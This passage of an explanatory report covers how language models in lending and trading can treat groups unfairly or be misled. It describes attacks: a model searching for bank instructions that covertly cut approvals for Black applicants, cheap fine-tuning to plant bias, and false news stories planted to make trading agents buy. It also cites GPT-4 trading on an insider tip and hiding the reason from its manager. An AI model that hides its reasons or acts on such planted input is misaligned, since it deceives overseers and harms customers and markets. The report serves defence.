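The bank should then compare errors. Suppose 600 of the applicants repaid their loans, and the first assistant approved 480 of them under both names and another 60 only under a man's name. It wrongly denied 10% of these borrowers under a man's name and 20% under a woman's. Its approval rates were equal only because it also approved 60 others, who later defaulted, under a woman's name but not a man's.

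Some of a model's decisions change after trivial edits to the text. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) used 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym, and about 5% of the decisions changed. Given that baseline, a 3% rate of changed decisions in a test for unfair treatment would not stand out, but 30 changes in the same direction would.

### FinTrust's two fairness tests

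Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *FINTRUST*, tested 11 models on a range of financial tasks, including two tests of fairness. One of these, the personal test, used the German Credit Dataset, a public set of loan records. Each model predicted whether a customer would default, and the researchers then changed the customer's age, sex or race to see whether the prediction changed.

The industry test asked whether to buy or sell shares in companies from the Russell 3000, a broad US index, and gave no other information. A fair model should favour buying about equally often in every industry. The researchers measured the differences with *Cohen's d*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread within the groups:

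d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

If a model's average score for buying is 0.6 for banks and 0.5 for steelmakers, and scores within each industry have a standard deviation of 0.2, d is 0.5. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

The table shows eight of the models. The first three columns of figures come from the personal test, and the last gives the average size of d in the industry test.

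| Model | Reasoning model | Same answer, correct | Same answer, wrong | Answer changed | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1 | Yes | 63.9% | 27.1% | 9.0% | 0.23 |
| DianJin-R1 | Yes | 60.3% | 22.3% | 17.4% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 39.1% | 40.6% | 20.3% | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 31.0% | 38.6% | 30.4% | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 21.2% | 37.4% | 41.4% | 1.18 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 21.2% | 22.1% | 56.7% | 1.17 |
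| Qwen3 | Yes | 13.6% | 20.3% | 66.2% | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 | No | 2.5% | 2.2% | 95.3% | 0.35 |

Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1, two small models trained for finance, did best on the personal test, and DeepSeek-V3 did best on the industry test. Stable answers are not necessarily good, though. Fin-R1 was right 69% of the time, while a model that predicted "no default" for everybody would be perfectly stable and right 70% of the time on the full German dataset, where 700 of the 1,000 borrowers were good risks.

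Hu and colleagues report that reasoning models did significantly worse on the personal test, and suggest that reasoning at length draws attention to personal details. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer more often than DeepSeek-V3. But the two best models are also reasoning models, and Llama 4, which is not one, did worst by far. The researchers also used a setting that makes answers vary from run to run, and they don't report how often answers changed when the application stayed the same, so some of the changes are probably due to chance.

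The industry scores need similar caution. The researchers used a model's probabilities of "buy" and "sell" where these were available, and otherwise counted its "buy" answers. Counting answers may partly explain the high scores of models such as o4-mini.

### The same news about different companies

In *Are LLMs Rational Investors?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025) inserted the names of 600 Chinese companies in turn into 24 news items and ten exchanges between companies and investors. They rewrote amounts of money as proportions so that a fine, for example, would weigh equally on large and small companies. Each of 23 models then scored every version.

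Most models' scores depended on the company's name. Scores correlated little with the company's size, but some models gave lower scores to whole industries. ChatGLM2-6B, for instance, consistently scored media and defence companies lower. Training on financial text did not help, as FinQwen's scores varied more than those of Qwen-14B, the general model it came from.

The researchers tried four remedies on five models. The first had the model reason step by step before scoring. The second removed irrelevant text in a separate call, and the third replaced the company's name. The fourth, FinCausal, gave the model relevant entries from a collection of 200,000 statements about cause and effect in finance, for example that poor sales lead to losses. The table shows the variance of the scores (lower is better).

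| Remedy | GLM-4 | ChatGLM3-Turbo | MiniCPM-2B | Xuanyuan2-6B | Baichuan2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1.07 | 1.41 | 14.00 | 28.11 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 5.38 | 5.67 | 7.04 | 6.67 | 12.66 |
| Removing irrelevant text | 3.23 | 4.41 | 8.38 | 9.76 | 25.96 |
| Replacing the name | 0.71 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 1.24 | 12.69 |
| FinCausal | 0.77 | 2.20 | 1.20 | 10.11 | 8.76 |

FinCausal reduced the variance of the worst model by more than two-thirds. Step-by-step reasoning helped the two worst models but made the three best several times less consistent. Replacing the name was the most reliable remedy. It barely changed the three best models, which suggests that most of their variance came from chance rather than from the names.

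These are older models, and the results cover only Chinese companies. A brokerage also can't always hide a company's name, because the same event may matter more to one company than another. A recall of ginger biscuits is worse news for Pellow than for a supermarket that also sells them.

### Newer models, and details that stand in for race

Basu and Chakraborty tested 11 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on invented decisions in ten fields such as lending, hiring and finance. Changing a name or another sign of race or sex altered 2.2% of decisions on average, and at most 4.7% in any field. Both figures are within the 5% that harmless edits produced. But each field's figure rests on only about 110 pairs, and the rates do not show whether the changes favoured one group.

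Investment recommendations depended much more on who supplied the analysis. Changing the source's credentials altered 22.6% of them, and describing the same facts more positively or negatively altered 20.4%. In one example, a model changed its advice from "buy" to "hold" when the source changed from a top JP Morgan analyst to a retail investor's blog, although the company's figures were the same. A brokerage may want its assistant to give some sources more weight than others, but this puts companies like Pellow that no large bank covers at a disadvantage, and an attacker can easily invent a credential.

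Basu and Chakraborty propose having the model extract the relevant facts and a program decide by written rules, similar to the fixed formula for a loan covenant. This roughly halved the rate of changed decisions for the typical model, but GPT-5.2's rate rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because it extracted the facts inconsistently. In finance, about 10% of decisions still changed.

Even when a lender leaves out names, other details can stand in for race. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 8,373 real US mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. A second version of each application kept the applicant's finances but replaced the neighbourhood figures with those of a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Three of four small open models denied the original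 version significantly more often. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York with Llama-3.1-8B.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, had an average gap of only 0.6 points and would have passed a test of decisions alone, but the reasons it gave were less equal. When it denied both versions of a New York application, it gave "other" as a reason in 51.3% of cases with the Hispanic neighbourhood and 7.7% with the white one. An applicant can't correct or dispute "other", so a tester should compare the reasons as well as the decisions.

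Instructions to be fair had mixed effects. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood reduced its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but asking it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. A general instruction not to discriminate raised Qwen2.5-7B's gap from 4.1 to 6.8. Deleting the neighbourhood figures would have removed the gap in this test, because the two versions would have been identical, but in practice an address might still reveal the neighbourhood.

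The applications contained no credit scores, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. Agarwal and colleagues also used a prompt format that the models were not trained on, which could have made the fairness instructions in particular less effective. The results do not contradict those of Basu and Chakraborty, who changed different details and tested more capable models.

Tests that look only at yes-or-no decisions may also miss differences in what a customer is offered. *RupeeBias* (2026) varied identifiers such as caste, religion and disability in otherwise identical requests for economic guidance in India, and the outputs of nine models differed by 20.2% on average.

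### Can an attacker make a model less fair?

There is little direct evidence, and the clearest comes from a test of one small model. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically white. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with white names. Its decision differed within only 22 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10.

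They then had a second model search for instructions that would lower approvals for Black applicants while leaving those for white applicants about the same. None of the instructions it found called for racial discrimination. The table shows the best instruction from each of four searches, tested on 500 new pairs.

| Search | Approved, white names | Approved, Black names | Instructions mention the applicant's name |
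|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.6% | 10.0% | Yes |
| 2 | 24.4% | 2.8% | Yes |
| 3 | 15.6% | 7.8% | No |
| 4 | 19.6% | 17.8% | No |

The two large gaps came from instructions that told the model to consider the name, and a person reviewing those instructions could notice this. The third set of instructions did not mention names, but with it the model still approved Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants. The fourth gap was nine applicants in 500.

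The model's activations suggest why this is possible. Tripathy and Buckmann calculated the average difference that a Black name made to them. When they magnified this difference and added it to the activations for applications with white names, almost all of the 32 approvals they tested became denials. Adding the difference between two names of the same race had much less effect. The model had therefore kept information about race that it normally did not use.

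This attacker has to change the bank's own instructions, as an employee, an intruder or a supplier of ready-made prompts could. An applicant normally can't, and the study did not test whether text hidden in an application would have the same effect. An attacker who can retrain the model has an easier task. Adjusting 5,888 of its 12 billion parameters, for less than a dollar of computing, made it consistently biased. A pass on the matched test applies only to the instructions and model tested, so a bank should repeat the test whenever either changes.

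No comparable experiment seems to exist for hiring or investment advice. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) cites an audit in which malicious context amplified bias in diffusion language models. That audit was not about lending, and diffusion models have a different design from the models discussed here.

### Defences that work less well for some people

A defence can be unfair to a group by rejecting more of its genuine requests or by protecting it less well. Researchers have measured both for customers who don't write in English.

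*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested 19 guards, which are models that check each of an agent's actions before it happens. The study translated only the user's request and left the proposed actions unchanged. Translating the requests into Amharic made one mid-sized guard block 5.0 percentage points more of the harmless actions, or about 43 more out of 868. A smaller guard caught 7.4 points fewer attacks. Sometimes a single request accounted for most of the difference. One guard blocked 12% of the steps that followed one English instruction and 92% when that instruction was in Turkish.

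Not every guard showed this effect. The guards built on leading commercial models barely changed between languages, and one specialised guard made fewer false rejections in every other language than in English. A brokerage therefore can't learn from a test in English whether its guard treats Turkish-speaking customers worse.

A model can also protect some groups less than others even when its false rejection rates are equal across them. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), one moderation model wrongly flagged harmless text at similar rates in every language. It missed 9% to 24% of implicit hate speech in nine languages, but 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in Latin letters.

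*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that detectors of machine-written text wrongly flagged many English essays by non-native speakers but almost none by American college applicants, who were presumably native speakers. Non-native writers tend to use a narrower range of words and grammar, which makes their text more predictable. A filter that rejects predictable news articles might therefore be more likely to reject genuine reports by journalists working in a second language, but nobody seems to have measured this.

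### What news filters may do to small companies

The case against source lists also rests more on argument than on test results. Lu and Zhang tested a list of frequent publishers, and it did not reduce average accuracy. But an average over widely covered events would hardly change if forecasts for a few obscure companies got worse. If only a local newspaper covers Pellow's factory, the list removes that coverage but may keep Pellow's own press releases, because paid newswires publish often.

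Studies of AI search make the concern plausible. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) found that news citations were heavily concentrated among a few outlets. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found that 41.3% of the news that search engines returned to local users was domestic, and that the domestic share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower for language models. A list of frequent publishers could narrow this selection further.

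Having a model rate each outlet's credibility might not help. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) found that models rated popular and US outlets more accurately than small, new or foreign ones. *MEDIAREF* (2026) found that models often produced little useful information about local newspapers, perhaps because few outsiders have assessed them.

Filters that read the articles may also make more mistakes on some articles than on others. One guard in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) wrongly flagged 1.77% of harmless prompts that contained one suspicious-looking word or phrase and 10.62% of those that contained three. For the same reason, a filter for injected instructions could reject more genuine news about cybersecurity companies than about other companies. Zhang and Stadie do not report whether their filter removed more genuine news about small companies than about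 large ones.

### Reporting errors by group

The remedy is to calculate the false rejection rate separately for each group. Suppose a filter checks 10,000 genuine articles and wrongly rejects 500, or 5%. If 9,000 of the articles come from large outlets and the filter rejects 360 of those, the rate for large outlets is 4%. The other 140 rejections come from the 1,000 articles by local outlets, a rate of 14%, which the overall figure hides. The operator should also report the false acceptance rate for each group, since a group can receive too little protection. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) warns that safety tests without such a breakdown will miss the groups that models protect least.

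Small groups need enough test items. With 1,000 genuine articles, a measured rate of 5% is accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points, but with 50 it could be off by 6.

The test should also use comparable items for each group. One classifier in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. Much of the difference disappeared when the researchers compared identical sentences about different groups, because the original test included more difficult sentences about Black people. An operator comparing local and national outlets should match articles by subject and length. If a gap remains, the operator can have a person review flagged articles from the affected outlets, or look for a second source, before rejecting them.

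Customers are harder to break down by group because a bank may not know their ethnicity or be allowed to record it. Matched applications avoid this problem because the tester supplies the attribute. The bank can run them through both the filter and the model and count how often each version gets through.

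## Running a defended system: limits, records and legal duties

A filter that treats every publisher and customer alike will still miss some false stories. Suppose the invented supermarket order gets past every defence, and the trading assistant is about to buy Pellow Foods shares because of it. The loss then depends on how much the assistant can buy and whether anyone can stop it in time.

### Capping the loss

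Suppose the assistant spends $16,000 of a $20,000 account on Pellow, as the agent tested by Wang and Saxena typically did. If the price falls by 5% when the supermarket denies the story, the loss is

without a cap: 16,000 × 5% = $800

with a $2,000 cap: 2,000 × 5% = $100

The assistant is equally wrong both times. The cap does not depend on judging whether the story is true, so a more convincing story cannot defeat it.

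Half of the $20,000 in the study was margin (money borrowed from the broker), so the $800 loss is 8% of the customer's own $10,000. An agent that spent the same share of its money without borrowing would buy $8,000 of shares and lose $400.

The operator needs to cap the total holding in one company and purchases per day as well as single orders, because eight orders of $2,000 still add up to $16,000. In Wang and Saxena's two-month test with false good news every day, the account's largest fall from its peak grew by an average of 7.9 percentage points across six shares, and by 16.7 points for Microsoft.

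The same $2,000 limit also reduces the profit on a genuine 5% rise to $100, down from $800. It does little against false bad news, which makes an agent sell and miss later gains. In the two-month test, such news left the agent an average of $309 worse off. Capping sales as tightly as purchases could trap a customer in a falling share, so it may be better to send unusually large sales to a person.

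The cap should run in ordinary software and use the broker's figures for what the customer owns. Ren and colleagues describe a test in which tampering with an agent's own records led to a 61% loss, and its risk control failed. In another study they cite, attackers manipulated a language model acting as risk manager and reversed its decision on more than 95% of the days when an attack was possible.

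In a safer design, the agent can only propose an order. A separate program checks the agent's identity, its permissions and any approvals, then issues a one-time code for that exact trade. Ren and colleagues report a small test in which this design blocked all 36 unauthorised orders and passed all eight valid ones. An agent with the rules written in its prompt accepted 20 of the 36. The Pellow purchase would still go through if it was within the agent's permissions, so the cap would determine the loss.

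### Delaying large orders

A delay gives time for a denial to appear, but the system has to search again before it trades to find it. If the story is true, the price may rise while the system waits.

Suppose a ten-minute delay costs 0.5% of the order when the story is true. When the story is false, the delay exposes it half the time and so avoids a 5% loss. On a $2,000 order, waiting costs $10 for a true story and saves an average of $50 for a false one. If p is the share of orders that rest on false stories, the delay pays for itself when

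p × 50 > (1 − p) × 10

which means when p is above one in six. If false stories are rarer than that, delaying every order loses money on average.

The break-even point is the same for an order of any size, because the cost and the saving both grow in proportion to the order. Delaying large orders is still worthwhile, because one large loss can do lasting damage to an account. An operator can also delay orders that rest on a single recent report, since such reports are probably false more often than others.

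### Approval by a person

A reviewer who sees only "buy $2,000 of Pellow Foods" has little reason to refuse. The approval screen should show the article behind the order, its publisher and publication time, any warning from a filter, and whether an independent source has reported the same event. Ren and colleagues advise directing reviewers to the original records because people tend to trust automated summaries too readily.

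Approval also conflicts with one reason for using an agent, that it can trade while its owner is asleep. A practical compromise is to let small orders through at night and hold larger ones until morning.

### Stopping when sources disagree

If two price suppliers give different prices for Pellow, the operator can stop trading the share without knowing which supplier is wrong. The operator can also stop if a news site reports the supermarket order and the supermarket denies it. A lack of confirmation is weaker evidence than a denial that a report is false, because a true exclusive also begins with one report.

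Wang and Saxena recommend comparing separate feeds but did not test it.

An attacker might also publish contradictory stories just to stop an agent from trading. A stop should therefore block new purchases of the affected share and alert a person. It should not sell everything automatically, because that would give the attacker another way to force a trade.

### What brokers require

In September 2026, Robinhood began offering trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). The agents run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and customers can limit how much an agent trades at a time. According to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, customers approve each trade unless they change the default setting.

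Customers can also connect an outside agent. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns that such an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to. The comparison site Finder reports that Robinhood's approval feature was not yet available to everyone with an outside agent.

Interactive Brokers started more cautiously. In June 2026 it required customers to approve every order an AI model drafted (Chmiel, 2026, *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude*). It now offers some customers trading without this approval, on conditions set out in its *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*.

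| Condition | Robinhood | Interactive Brokers, trading without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Money the agent can use | A dedicated account | A separate part of the account, funded with cash |
| Approval of each order | On by default for Robinhood's own agents | Not needed once the customer qualifies |
| How to qualify | For an outside agent, a main account in good standing | An individual account without margin, and at least ten trades in two weeks with approval of each order |
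| Borrowing and short selling | Depends on the products offered to agents | Not allowed |
| Who is responsible for the trades | The customer | The customer |

These conditions limit the damage from a false story, but they do not make an agent less likely to treat it as true, because none of them requires the agent to verify the news it trades on.

An outside agent connected to Robinhood can trade only in its own account, but it can read the balances, transactions and account numbers of all the customer's accounts. A cap on orders would not stop a deceived agent from revealing that information. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists a tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, but a separate tool places the order, so an operator should make the simulation compulsory.

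Interactive Brokers also slows down agents' orders and bars agents from buying penny stocks, which are often easy to manipulate. But it warns in its risk notice that linking an AI provider, including an agent that works through a web browser, gives the provider full control of the account "without any controls or limits". This is hard to reconcile with the separate, restricted fund, so customers should check which connections the restrictions cover.

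In its *Automation and Software Disclosure*, Interactive Brokers asks customers with automated systems to name the software. Customers who send orders through the company's programming interface must also say whether a person approves the orders.

### What to record for each decision

After a suspicious trade, the operator needs to know what the assistant read and why nothing stopped the order. The table shows a minimum record for the Pellow purchase.

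| Item | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The article exactly as the model received it, the prices, and any notes the model read from memory |
| Sources | The publisher, the web address and the search that found the article |
| Time | When the article appeared, when the system collected it and when the model used it |
| Model version | The model, its instructions and its settings |
| Defence verdicts | The result of each filter, and the number of independent sources found |
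| Final action | The order proposed, any reduction by the cap, any approval, and the broker's confirmation |

Research systems rarely keep records this complete. In their November 2026 survey, Ren and colleagues looked for five things needed to reconstruct a decision: dated inputs, the agent's reasoning, the link between the order and its purpose, the model version, and any human intervention. No study recorded more than three. Two live trading tests, for example, recorded the inputs, reasoning and order links but not the model version or human interventions.

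The studies most often recorded reasoning and dated inputs. Few kept human approvals or records from outside the agent, such as broker statements. The survey covers published research, so brokers may keep better records. Its classifications are provisional, partly because the team could read some studies only in summary.

The survey's list of ten useful kinds of evidence omits filter verdicts. Without them, an operator cannot tell whether a filter missed the false article or the system failed to act on a warning.

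The record should include the agent's explanation, but only as a claim to check. In one experiment that Ren and colleagues cite, GPT-4 traded on an insider tip and usually hid the real reason from its manager. The agent should not be able to edit or delete the records.

### Responding to a suspected manipulation

Most alarms may be false, so the first response should be cheap and easy to reverse. A reasonable sequence is:

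1. Block new purchases of the affected share and cancel pending orders. At Interactive Brokers, revoking an agent's access does not automatically cancel its orders.
2. Save the article and the web page immediately, because the attacker may delete them.
3. Trace the trade back to the article, then find every other decision that used it.
4. Remove the false claim from the agent's memory and compare its record of holdings with the broker's.
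5. Have a person decide whether to keep or sell the shares.

Ren and colleagues describe an invented case in which a reviewer traces two orders for Nvidia shares to an altered headline. The reviewer can leave alone a bond trade that didn't use the headline. The agent's records show 3,000 Nvidia shares, but the broker's show 2,800 because the broker only partly filled the second order.

Tracing a failure is harder when several agents work together. On a benchmark of failed tasks, the best automatic method found the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. Clear records of which agent passed on a false claim would reduce the need to guess.

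A review should begin when a news story turns out to be false, even if the account has made money, because the median loss from a successful attack was zero in one study of trading teams. A single rerun without the story is weak evidence of whether it changed the decision. In tests that Ren and colleagues cite, leading models repeated their own decisions on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time.

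### Testing again after a model update

Suppliers can change a hosted model without telling its users, who may then be relying on a defence that nobody has tested on the new model. Asking the model the same few questions every day can reveal a sudden change.

After a known update, the operator should repeat the clean runs, harmless controls and attacks on both the old and new versions, and also test the new version with attacks designed for it. The genuine news in the test should be more recent than the model's training data. Otherwise, the training data may include the real events, which could make the model seem better at detecting invented ones than it is.

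The test also has to be large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance. If false stories succeed in 10 of 100 cases with the old version and 16 of 100 with the new one, the difference could easily be due to chance, but with 40 and 64 successes in 400 cases each, that is unlikely. If the old version is no longer available, the operator can lower the cap on orders until the new version passes.

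### When many agents read the same story

A false story that reaches many agents could also move the market. Wang and Saxena's figure of about $16,000 is for one simulated agent, so any total for a market is an estimate:

total purchases = N × f × 16,000

Here N is the number of agents that read the story and f is the share that act on it. If 1,000 agents with similar accounts all acted, they would buy $16 million of shares, or $2 million with a $2,000 cap per agent. Nobody has measured f in a live market, and real accounts differ in size.

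The effect on prices is even less certain. Wang and Saxena estimate that one agent's order in a thinly traded share would worsen its own price by a total of $5 to $20. They expect the effect to grow faster than the number of agents when orders arrive within seconds of each other, but they did not test this. Small random delays would spread the orders out.

Laboratory evidence on whether agents copy one another is mixed. Ren and colleagues cite Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents followed the crowd less than people did. In another study, models largely copied the analyst's rating in a report, even when the rating was fake.

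*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, describes a different risk. Simulated traders that learned by trial and error which actions make money also learned, without communicating, to trade less aggressively. This increased their joint profits but made prices less informative.

In a second set of simulations, when trend-following was strong, traders that could plan ahead pushed a price up and then sold to investors following the trend (Dou, 2026, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*). The simulated traders did not read news, so the results cannot show how language-model agents would react to a false story.

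Goldstein argues that such simulations are credible because an algorithm cannot distinguish a simulation from a real market. But the simulated market may differ from a real one in ways that change what the algorithms learn. If the results apply to real markets, regulators have a problem, because they usually look for communication or intent when they investigate collusion.

The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that AI traders with similar positions could amplify a market shock. According to Ren and colleagues, the Bank said a year later that it was using simulations to study when agents might herd.

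### Laws against false stories

Spreading a false story to move a share price was illegal long before trading agents existed. Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers anyone who spreads false or misleading signals about a security's price when they know, or should know, that the information is false. The UK has kept its own version. In the US, Rule 10b-5 prohibits untrue statements of important facts in connection with buying or selling securities, and courts require proof of intent or, in most cases, recklessness.

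These laws are aimed at the attacker, whom the victim may never identify. Article 16 of the regulation also requires firms that arrange or execute trades in the EU to report suspected manipulation to the authorities without delay, which is another reason to save the false article.

### The EU AI Act and credit scoring

The AI Act treats systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to resist attempts to change their results by manipulating inputs. A bank's review of Pellow's loan would fall outside this category because Pellow is a company.

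The Act's 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as credit scoring, until December 2027 at the latest. A lender should therefore check the current consolidated version of the Act for the date.

High-risk systems must also log events automatically, and the logs must be available for at least six months. Ren and colleagues note that algorithmic trading is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so this duty may not apply to a trading agent.

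### What financial regulators expect

Ren and colleagues also summarise the main texts from financial regulators.

| Text | Date | What it means for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2, from US bank regulators | April 2026 | Replaces earlier guidance on the risks of models, but excludes generative AI and agents |
| Annual report of FINRA, which oversees US brokers | December 2025 | Expects testing, monitoring and human oversight of agents |
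| SS1/23, from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority | Amended April 2026 | Applies model-risk principles to all models that inform business decisions, including AI |
| Briefing from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator | February 2026 | Holds a firm fully responsible for trading algorithms it gets from others |
| RTS 6, an EU regulation on algorithmic trading | In force since 2018 | Requires testing, checks before orders, live monitoring and a way to shut an algorithm down |

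RTS 6 is binding law, while the other texts mainly set out what supervisors expect. None of the surveyed texts prescribes a format for an agent's records. US brokers must store electronic records so that nobody can alter or delete them without leaving a trace, but it is unclear whether this requirement covers an agent's prompts and memory.

These duties fall on firms and don't settle who pays when a customer's own agent trades on a false story. Both brokers' terms make the customer responsible for the agent's trades. Robinhood says that hosting an agent is not financial advice, and Roberts describes the legal position as unclear. In June 2026, Democratic members of a US House committee asked the Securities and Exchange Commission for its position, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.
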